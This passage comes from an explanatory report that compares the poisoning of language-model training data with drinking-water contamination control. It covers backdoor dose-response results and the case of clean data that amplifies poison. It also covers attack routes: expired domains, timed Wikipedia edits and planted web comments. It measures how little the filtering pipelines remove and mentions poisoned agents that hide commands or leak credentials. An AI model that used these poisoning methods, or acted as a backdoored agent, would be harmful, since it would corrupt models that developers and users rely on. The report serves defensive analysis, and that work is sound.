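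A larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. Five examples, which had no effect on the smaller model, produced a 58% success rate in a 7-billion-parameter version, and the rate reached its maximum by 15. The number of additional parameters also mattered. With 25 poisoned examples, halving the rank, which controls that number, reduced the success rate in the smaller model from 100% to 53%. Lelle kept the clean data fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together, and the experiment cannot show which determined the result. It does show that tests on a small model may overestimate how many poisoned examples a larger one needs.

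Complexity is a plausible reason why one behaviour takes 25 examples and another 1,000. Lelle's filter had to change a one-word answer, whereas the agent had to add a command to its normal work and then not mention it. But the reason is uncertain because the experiments also differ in their models, training settings and definitions of success, and none varied complexity alone.

In image classifiers, the effect of a given number of poisoned images can depend on the kind of attack, the training schedule and the random seed, even when the task stays the same. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, needed effectively clean models for comparison, but their software did not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so they planted ten poisoned images among 50,000. These ten images raised the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point for two kinds of attack, but by about 11 points for a third. Even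 with 5,000 poisoned images, one of the attacks failed to install properly in 3 of 11 runs. When Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training, all 11 runs succeeded.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data makes poison work, whereas all the results above are consistent with clean data weakening poison or leaving it unchanged. The team took 5,000 lists of numbers that a model had written while instructed to answer everything in German. The lists contained no German, and each came with a request that mentioned the name Michael. A fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written without the instruction, for users with other names or none, the model answered in German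 to 72% of test questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

The longer training did not cause the effect, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the full mixture still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced at most 4% German. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect was strongest when about 30% of the examples were poisoned, and absent when all or none were.

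The proposed explanation is that clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with speaking German, and training tends to attribute it to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger and without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

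L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it unchanged. As the matching clean data grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), a ceiling that, for a given c, depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

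The experiments match the model on both points. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the trained model gave no German answers, and with 100,000 clean lists it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait. Clean data can therefore remove an obstacle to learning a backdoor, but a minimum amount of poison is still necessary.

If a developer trains a test model on a suspicious set of documents and finds nothing wrong, the set may still be harmful, because the same documents could have a different effect in a larger mixture.

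It is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining, because Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier. It may not, because they found that further clean data weakened the effect again at very low shares of poison, where a batch contains less than one poisoned example on average. Pretraining is far below that level. If 250 poisoned documents were spread across 260 billion tokens, there would be one in roughly every 500 batches of the size used for Pythia, about 2 million tokens. However, a web corpus contains clean text on almost every subject and in almost every format, so it probably provides some of the contrast that poison needs to work.

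### Why a concentration limit works for water and not for a corpus

A limit on a contaminant's concentration in drinking water protects people by limiting their dose, because the dose is the concentration multiplied by the volume they drink, and people drink roughly similar volumes. EPA assumed one litre a day, so someone who drinks three litres receives three times the assumed dose, a difference that a regulator can cover with a safety margin. The size of the reservoir does not affect the dose, because each person drinks only a tiny part of it.

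A model takes in the whole corpus, so its dose is the share of poison multiplied by the size of the corpus, which differs greatly between models and keeps increasing. Suppose a regulator set the limit at 0.00016% of tokens, based on the 13-billion-parameter result. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, this would permit 250 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used, which is enough for a backdoor. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would permit about 24 million poisoned tokens, or some 14,400 documents, 58 times the number that worked. It would permit about 5,700 documents in the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and nearly 20,000 in JoyAI-LLM Flash's 20.7 trillion.

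A count of documents avoids this problem but makes the barriers' job harder. If strangers poison web pages at a constant rate, a corpus 58 times as large will contain 58 times as much poison. To leave the same number of poisoned documents, the barriers must achieve an additional 1.8-log removal. A developer that doubles its corpus would therefore have to remove a larger fraction of the poison, unlike a water utility, which can double its output and still remove the same fraction of parasites.

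This argument assumes that the number of poison documents still determines whether an attack works at 15 trillion tokens, which no published experiment has tested. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, about one poison document appeared per billion tokens. The same 250 documents in 15 trillion tokens would be about 60 billion tokens apart. Since clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, the backdoor might weaken more between one document and the next, and the required number of documents would then rise with the size of the corpus. The experiments found no sign of this up to 260 billion tokens, so a cautious regulator would not rely on larger corpora requiring more poison.

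Souly and colleagues counted the poisoned examples that a model saw during training, which may differ from the number of poisoned documents in the corpus because documents can be repeated. The Olmo team gives the example of a mix that repeats the best-rated documents seven times. If seven readings of one document have the same effect as seven different documents, 36 well-rated poisoned documents could have the effect of 250. Nobody has shown that they do, but to guard against the possibility, a limit would have to count exposures rather than distinct documents.

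Some kinds of harm do follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted text reduces the general quality of a model. They pretrained poisoned and clean models under otherwise identical conditions, measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ C × (share of poison)^a

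Halving the share would halve the damage if the exponent a were 1, and cut it to a quarter if a were 2. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions the exponent should be 2. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the uneven influence of rare examples. C and a also changed with model size and training length, so even a limit written as a share would not guarantee the same quality in every model.

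A planted preference or attitude may belong with this second kind of harm. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports such an attack in fine-tuning, where 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, the same 40% share. The biased company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining therefore may not follow the same rule as a backdoor. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it can rarely contradict the backdoor. But a planted opinion about Boeing competes with all the other text about Boeing in the corpus, which would explain why the proportion matters. If this reasoning is right, regulators would need to limit the number of poisoned examples for backdoors and their share of the data for broad changes in quality or opinion, much as they set separate limits for different contaminants in water.

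### Is there a safe dose?

Even with the right unit, someone must choose the number. For waterborne microbes, risk assessors commonly use the exponential dose-response model:

P = 1 − exp(−r × dose)

P is the probability that a person becomes infected, the dose is the average number of organisms swallowed, and r is the chance that any one of them survives the body's defences and starts an infection. The model assumes that the organisms act independently and that one can be enough to infect someone. With the 4% to 16% chance per oocyst that EPA estimated for *Cryptosporidium*, ten oocysts would infect between about a third and four fifths of the people who swallowed them. At low doses P is almost equal to r × dose, so halving the dose halves the risk. No dose above zero is free of risk in this model, which fits EPA's goal of zero.

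The closest equivalent of P for poisoned data is the probability that a training run acquires the backdoor. Under the exponential model, doubling the dose can never more than double this probability. The pretraining results do not fit this pattern. Souly and colleagues carried out 24 runs with 100 poisoned documents, and none acquired the backdoor. If 250 documents gave each run a 90% chance of acquiring it, the exponential model would predict a 60% chance with 100 documents, or about 14 of the 24 runs.

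Lelle's fine-tuning results depart from the exponential model in the same way. They measure a slightly different quantity, the average share of triggered inputs on which the filter fails, but the shape of the curve is still informative. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponential model, with r chosen to match the observed result at 15 examples.

| Poisoned examples | Success rate observed by Lelle | Exponential model matched at 15 |
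|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% |
| 15 | 31% | 31% |
| 20 | 73% | 39% |
| 24 | 94% | 45% |

The observed curve is S-shaped. It stays flat at first, climbs steeply over a narrow range and then levels off. The equation fitted to the Llama results has the same form. A likely reason is that poison documents do not act independently. Each one shifts the model's parameters slightly in the same direction, and the behaviour appears only after enough of these shifts have accumulated. A single organism can start an infection because it multiplies in the body, but a document in a corpus does not copy itself.

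An S-shaped curve is good news for defenders, because a filter that removes half of the poison could turn an almost certain backdoor into an unlikely one. Under the exponential model, the same filter would only halve the risk from a small amount of poison. In the pretraining experiments, for example, removing 60% of 250 documents would have left 100, a number that never worked. That is a removal of only about 0.4-log, which would be very modest for a water filter. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more documents to compensate. If the attacker planted 500, the same filter would leave 200, and nobody has reported what happens between 100 and 250.

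An S-shaped curve differs from a true threshold, an amount of poison below which there is no effect. Part of the apparent sharpness comes from how researchers define success. Pallakonda and colleagues required a 90% success rate, so their count of installed backdoors leaves out a run that reached 60%, although an agent that leaks credentials in three of five triggered requests is dangerous. Lelle's test used 60 hostile inputs, so it could not detect an effect smaller than one input in 60, or 1.7%. The unpoisoned filter already failed on one of the 60.

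The small number of runs also limits the conclusion. If the 24 pretraining runs with 100 documents were equivalent and independent trials, 24 failures would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success probability of up to about 12% per run. To show with the same confidence that a given number of poison documents succeeds in fewer than one training run in 10,000, a risk as low as California's target for recycled wastewater, researchers would need about 30,000 runs without a success. They would have to repeat those runs for every kind of poison they wanted the limit to cover.

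## Can the sources of training data be protected as a watershed is?

The first step in protecting a source of drinking water is to map the area that feeds it, which the US Safe Drinking Water Act requires each state to do for its public water systems. Planners then list possible sources of contamination in that area, such as manure, septic tanks or fuel stores. After the Walkerton outbreak, Ontario passed the Clean Water Act of 2006, which requires communities to assess existing and potential threats to their water and gives them power to deal with a threat before it becomes significant. If a source remains too risky, a utility can sometimes move its intake or switch to another river or well.

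Like a water utility, a developer of language models can map its sources, list threats and choose other sources, but with less success because it has almost no power over the people who write web pages. Even for water, EPA credits a watershed programme with only 0.5-log removal, so it would be unwise to expect more from the same idea on the web.

### Mapping the web and listing the threats

Common Crawl publishes a searchable index of the pages it has copied, which shows developers a large part of where their training data comes from. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched the index for sites linked to state propaganda, mainly the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of these sites in February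 2024. Later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that their apparent purpose was to flood training data rather than to reach human readers.

DFRLab found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later count is about 160 times the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but these articles promote a point of view and contain no known trigger. If the effect of a planted opinion depends on its share of the pages on a subject, 40,000 pages would matter little on widely covered subjects and much more on obscure ones.

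Blocking a list of bad domains doesn't remove copies of their text from other sites. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for runs of words that also appear in news coordinated by the Chinese state. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026), the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until they look like general background.

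Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results in nine languages. Trained coders had marked which results supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. The list missed more than half of these, which amounts to less than 0.3-log removal, because mainstream sites carried such text too. Language models that read the text did better, but the best scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Some of the marked pages may have expressed honest opinions, so the test shows how well a list finds a message, not how well it finds an attacker.

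The map can also mislead, because a site may show a crawler something that human visitors never see. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, sends unwanted AI crawlers to machine-generated pages unrelated to the site to waste their time. The company bases these pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, although nobody has shown that this works. It counted more than 50 billion requests from AI crawlers a day, nearly 1% of its traffic. A malicious site owner could serve crawlers false text instead, and a developer who checked the page in a browser would not see it.

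### Search results and trained models

A chatbot connected to a search engine can repeat planted text that its model never saw in training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on a personal website. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Pretraining takes weeks, so despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search rather than in their training data. An operator can fix this quickly by blocking the site from search results, whereas DFRLab considers full retraining the only remedy for text a model has already learned.

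Most published figures about the Pravda network concern chatbots that can search the web. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a test a month later in which 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in reply to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The paper calls such gaps data voids and argues that they explain the results better than successful manipulation of the models does. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

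Later audits suggest that the result depends heavily on the question and the language. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately targeted data voids. Two models gave 128 answers each, and about 70% of each model's answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

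*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. AI search assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the election. The paper attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. These audits therefore provide little evidence that Pravda articles have changed any trained model.

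Tests of trained models are fewer and mostly involve older text. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had copied that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same test did not get the model to reproduce text from a Russian disinformation site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The test could not show whether models train on articles from the Pravda network, because this model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of them.

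A model that fails the test may still have been trained on the text. Bergmanis and colleagues gave their own model the first half of each of 965 documents from its training data, and it rarely reproduced the rest. A model that does reproduce an article also does not necessarily express the article's opinions in its other answers.

Waight and colleagues measured opinions directly by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on Chinese state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers nearly 80% of the time. General Chinese web text had a smaller effect, so the language alone does not explain the shift. But the state-coordinated news came last in the training and was undiluted, whereas an ordinary corpus would mix it with far more text on other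 subjects and from other sources. State newspapers also write mainly for human readers, so their articles are not poison documents in the strict sense, even if they can change a model in a similar way.

### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

A source can also be clean when someone selects it but contaminated by the time a developer downloads it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways this could happen. One involves ten popular image datasets that contained only web addresses and captions or labels, so each user had to download the images again. Anyone who bought a lapsed domain could decide what later users received from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads in six months that such an attacker could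 have altered. They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

Language models are less exposed to this problem because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. A new owner cannot change an old copy, though their text can enter the next crawl.

The second weakness affected text. Developers usually train on snapshots of Wikipedia, and a snapshot preserves whatever an article contains when it is taken, even if an editor removes it minutes later. The timing of snapshots was predictable enough that an attacker could have placed malicious edits in an estimated 6.5% of English articles. Carlini and colleagues derived this estimate from past edits and changed no articles themselves. Accounting for safeguards such as blocked accounts would have lowered it.

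For the image datasets, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed adding a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this, and the researchers added an optional check to the tool that made about three quarters of the download requests. However, none of the three further datasets that appeared after the paper's first release included hashes.

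Their two proposals for Wikipedia come with estimates of how much they would remove:

- Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect 89.5% of articles from a malicious edit, a removal of about 1-log.
- It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections by trusted editors before release. This would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Five times less would survive, which corresponds to 0.7-log.

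Both estimates assume editors recognise the text as malicious, and the first also assumes the attacker does not keep putting it back. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshot procedure.

### What a check on a page can establish

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file was clean at that time. A digital signature on a whole snapshot also proves who released it. Both help protect against tampering between Common Crawl and the developer, but neither removes poison that was already in the data, just as a sealed pipe keeps out new contamination but does not clean the water inside it.

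Hashes also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, many of which site owners may only have resized or compressed. A more basic problem for web pages in general is that no trusted first version exists to compare them with.

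Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating new comments as a higher risk. This can establish roughly when a passage appeared but not why, and legitimate pages change constantly. About five months after the release of one of the image datasets, 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of these domains and found no malicious change, so flagging every change would be almost useless. The comparison would also miss a site that was already poisoned at the first crawl, since there would be no earlier copy.

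In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) recommends that government agencies require provenance records from the early stages of building a dataset, so that users can judge how much to trust the data. But if an ordinary website reposts a state news agency's article, the record can accurately name the website and still omit the agency that wrote it. Provenance may help most after someone has identified a bad source, because a developer with good records can then find every document from that source and every model trained on those documents.

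Such records would also let developers give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, as Graf and colleagues propose. Nobody has tested this. If a developer used only one in ten of these pages, both the poison and the honest text from them would fall by 1-log. Losing that much honest text may be acceptable, since Graf and colleagues detected comments on only 3.4% of crawled pages. Giving these pages less weight would not reduce the poison that attackers publish on their own sites.

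### Who has power over the web

Site owners could stop some poison before a crawler arrives by requiring people to log in to post, limiting how often each account can post, and removing repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of the pages with comments used one publishing program, WordPress, so a change to its default settings could protect more pages than most developers could influence. However, a login shows only that some account posted the text, and one person can open many accounts.

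The developer cannot require any of this. In a watershed, the authority that protects the water may be able to restrict what farms and factories do, and they are under the same government as the people who drink the water. A website's owner may be in another country and has no duty to the companies that copy its pages. Some owners want to keep AI crawlers out. Owners moderate comments mainly to keep their sites pleasant for visitors, which may not remove the text that would harm a model.

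Governments have more power, but mostly over what enters a corpus and little over what foreign publishers write. Since March 2022 the European Union has banned the distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets, and national regulators have restricted further domains. Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde treated these bans as a legal obligation when they built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. They excluded the listed domains, including the Pravda network, from its pretraining data.

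This is the closest existing parallel to legal protection of a water source, but it works like closing an intake, because the sites continue to publish and developers elsewhere can still collect their text. The list also needs constant maintenance, because a publisher can move to a new domain in minutes, far more easily than a factory can move to another river.

### The cost of choosing other sources

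Developers cannot clean up the web, so their strongest option is to take less from it, for instance by using older text. Olmo 3's last Common Crawl snapshot dates from December 2024, before most of the growth in archived Pravda pages. But an early cutoff excludes only poison added after it. The RT article that Llama reproduced was from January 2023. A model trained only on old text would also lack information about recent events and might rely more on search, where planted pages can reach users without being in the training data.

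Licensed text has a different weakness, because a licence lets the developer use a work but does not always identify someone responsible for it. A contract with a publisher usually does, but an open licence gives no such assurance. Wikipedia's text is openly licensed, and so is much computer code written by people nobody has checked.

Removing whole subjects is a blunter method. After blocking the banned domains, Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in their Russian data. They used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. It presumably also removed independent journalism and honest history, since it selected documents by subject, not by what they claimed. With less Russian text on the war, the training data may also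 contain less to counter any propaganda that remains.

Such losses would hurt smaller languages most. TildeOpen's corpus contained 397.4 billion tokens of English but only 9.8 billion of Latvian and 0.3 billion of Irish, even though its developers wanted more. The 420,000 tokens of poison that sufficed in the pretraining experiments would make up about 0.0001% of the English text and 0.14% of the Irish. The larger share could matter a great deal for a planted opinion, though perhaps not for a backdoor. To compensate for the shortage, Bergmanis and colleagues also repeated text in the smallest languages up to about 2.4 times, which would repeat any poison in it too.

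Using only a few trusted sites does not necessarily help these languages. Their datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English datasets do, and many of the smaller editions are easier to poison. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they analysed were more vulnerable to badly timed snapshots than the English one. In the most exposed edition, an attacker could have reached an estimated 25.3% of articles. Hershkovitz reports that material from the Pravda network has already entered some of Wikipedia's language editions, where blocking the network's own domains would not remove it.

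## How much injected text does ordinary data cleaning remove?

Poison that gets past source protection still has to survive the cleaning that every web page goes through before training. Graf and colleagues measured this in July 2026 for text that an outsider adds to someone else's page through a comment box. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the inclusion probability by multiplying three chances:

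inclusion probability = chance that a page accepts outside text × chance that text extraction keeps the addition × chance that the filters pass it

### From the comment box to the corpus

The team confirmed on private copies of common website software that a crawler would pick up a posted comment, and posted nothing on real websites. They then simulated adding text to 181,857 pages and ran the results through Dolma 3, the public cleaning pipeline behind the Olmo 3 models. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, so roughly one attempt in 750 would reach the corpus. The table splits the filters into their three parts and converts each pass rate to log removal, which the study itself does not do.

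| Step | Share that passes | Log removal |
|---|---|---|
| Page accepts outside text | 3.4% | 1.47 |
| Text extraction keeps the addition | 71.9% | 0.14 |
| Hand-written quality rules | 28.8% | 0.54 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 0.39 |
| Learned quality filter | 47.1% | 0.33 |
| All steps | 0.13% | 2.87 |

Half of the total comes from the first row, which describes the web rather than a treatment. A water utility earns no credit for farms that have no cattle, because its source measurements already reflect that. An attacker would also skip pages that accept no comments. The developer's cleaning starts with the second row and removes about 1.4-log, less than half the credit a conventional water plant receives for *Cryptosporidium*.

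Even the 1.4-log removal depends on the model being English-only. The language filter discards non-English pages regardless of what their comments contain. A developer of a multilingual model would keep many of those pages, and without the filter, total removal drops to about 1-log.

Text extraction removes little of a comment but can completely remove other kinds of outside text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text advertisements, because most slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that a text extractor cannot read. DFRLab found the same accidental protection on websites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that circulate state media.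 Common Crawl had stored many of the pages, but those DFRLab spot-checked contained no article text. A developer whose crawler runs scripts could lose this protection for ordinary articles.

Water regulators would ask how the filters perform against the contaminant most likely to get through, and Graf and colleagues tried a version of this test. They had a language model write comments containing false claims, check whether they survived the pipeline, and use the results to revise them over several rounds. The survival rate did not rise significantly. One likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes the score of a long page. Whole-page scoring also prevents the filters from detecting false claims in a comment. One comment saying that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed every step, on a page whose quality score was about 300 times the minimum.

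At web scale, a 1.4-log removal still leaves a large amount of injected text. DFRLab puts a single Common Crawl release at roughly 2 billion items. If 3.4% of them accept outside text and about 4% of additions survive cleaning, the release has room for some 2.7 million planted comments, over 10,000 times the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the 250 documents averaged about 1,700 tokens and contained planted text by design, while a comment is usually much shorter and shares its document with the page's legitimate text. Nobody has tested how many comments have the same effect as one poison document.

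The estimate has other weak points. Graf and colleagues identified comment systems from stored page code, which does not show whether a site blocks automated posts, so 3.4% may be too high. They tested only one pipeline and used Common Crawl to represent companies' private crawlers. The estimate also does not account for deduplication, which would remove repeated copies of a comment but few that an attacker had reworded.

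A check on a real corpus suggests that simulated filtering can at least give the right order of magnitude. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tracked pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages. A reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline let through 3.0% of the maze pages that Common Crawl had stored. At that rate, about one of the 34 maze pages in one crawl should have reached the released FineWeb corpus, and the researchers found one there.

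### What the filters discard along with the poison

Graf and colleagues also ran ordinary comments through the filters, and 7.2% passed, compared with 5.5% of the planted ones. The filters therefore removed most of the poison mainly because they remove most comments, whether planted or not.

Water filters, by contrast, can remove nearly all of a parasite while letting nearly all the water through. In one EPA-verified test, a membrane filter delivered 96% of the water that entered it. In another EPA test, using unusually difficult water full of algae or iron bacteria, a membrane still delivered 90%. The Oregon Health Authority (2025) recognises a removal of at least 4-log (99.99%) of the parasite *Cryptosporidium* for the membranes at one local utility.

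Log removal doesn't capture this difference, because it counts only the contaminant. A second measure, introduced here for the comparison, subtracts the logs of honest text that the same filter discards:

net removal = log₁₀(share of honest text that passes / share of poison that passes)

A filter that discards pages at random has a net removal of zero, however many it discards. A negative net removal means the filter raises the share of poison in what remains. For Dolma 3's filters, the net removal is log₁₀(7.2 / 5.5), or about 0.12-log, a tenth of their apparent 1.26-log.

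*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides a second set of measurements, based on 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that lets website owners send AI crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. Of the 322 responses checked by hand, 68% contained at least one mistake. The study ran all 2,000 through reconstructions of four public pipelines, alongside a sample of raw web pages and raw code files. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the pass rates.

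| Pipeline | Poison Fountain output that passes | Raw material that passes | Apparent removal | Net removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% | 0.89-log | −0.17-log |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% | 0.29-log | −0.52-log |
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.0-log | 0.3-log |
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% | 0.03-log | 0.01-log |

The DCLM pipeline discarded 99.8% of the raw pages along with the poison, so counting only the poison would overstate how good a barrier it is. The result is also imprecise, since 0.1% of the 968 text samples is a single document.

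The values for FineWeb and C4 are negative partly because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. If nearly all the raw pages that passed were English, about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb and 54% passed C4. Net removal measured against English pages alone would then be about 0.4-log for FineWeb and close to zero for C4.

Even FineWeb's 0.4-log removal had little to do with the planted mistakes. Most of the rejected text failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, because Poison Fountain's text is written in the style of technical manuals. Only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation passed FineWeb, a much smaller share than of the Poison Fountain text. Learned classifiers did not recognise the mistakes either. DCLM's classifier, applied on its own, rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text good enough to keep, against 11.2% of the real English pages.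 Among the hand-checked code samples, the share with mistakes was 66.5% before the StarCoder2 filters and 65.2% after.

No one has shown that Poison Fountain's output changes a model, so the researchers also tested documents from three published attacks that did change models. They paired each poisoned document with its clean original so that differences in language or subject would not affect the comparison. The pass rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version passed more often.

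### When developers replace the discarded pages

Whether low selectivity matters depends on what a developer does after discarding a page. Suppose one raw page in 10,000 carries poison and the developer wants a corpus of a billion pages. The table applies the Dolma 3 pass rates, using ordinary comments to stand for all unpoisoned pages. The last row shows a hypothetical filter that is as selective as a good membrane, passing 90% of unpoisoned pages and removing 99.99% (4-log) of the poison.

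| Approach | Raw pages needed | Pages in the corpus | Poisoned pages left | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 billion | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Filter, accept a smaller corpus | 1 billion | 72 million | 5,500 | 1 in 13,100 |
| Filter, replace discarded pages | 13.9 billion | 1 billion | 76,400 | 1 in 13,100 |
| Membrane-like filter, replace discarded pages | 1.1 billion | 1 billion | 11 | 1 in 90 million |

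Filtering reduces the number of poisoned pages by 1.26-log if the developer accepts a smaller corpus, but by only 0.12-log if the developer refills the corpus from the same web, because the replacement pages bring in poison at the same rate. The share of poison is the same in both cases. Filtering therefore does little against a planted opinion if the effect depends on the opinion's share of the corpus, and it protects against a backdoor only if the developer trains on fewer pages.

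The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) worked with replacement in this sense. They filled a budget of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of more than 9 trillion. Looser filters would have enlarged the pool, but the model would still have read about 6 trillion tokens. The team also repeated the best-rated pages up to seven times, which could cancel up to about 0.85-log of removal for any poison on those pages.

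Developers may also come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) trained models on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. These larger models could also tolerate large amounts of added junk, such as random strings or pages with their words shuffled.

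Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of a much larger Common Crawl collection could beat filtering at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about a million times as many as were used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model, estimated the same way. They measured how well models predict clean text, which would not reveal a backdoor, and they acknowledge that someone could construct harmful data that looks like high-quality text. A developer who followed their result and dropped the Dolma 3 filters would admit about 18 times as many planted comments from the same pages.

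### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite noisy web pages in cleaner prose before training. This barrier against poison resembles disinfection more than filtration, because the page stays in the corpus and developers don't have to replace it.

Graf and colleagues tested it on four kinds of poison from earlier research by Zhang and colleagues. They used 257 to 310 documents of each kind, all of which had passed the quality filters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each paragraph separately in the style of Wikipedia, and they checked whether the working part of the poison was still there. The last column is again converted from their percentages.

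| What the poison contains | What the team looked for | Survived rewriting | Log removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| An instruction repeated word for word after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% | 0.2 |

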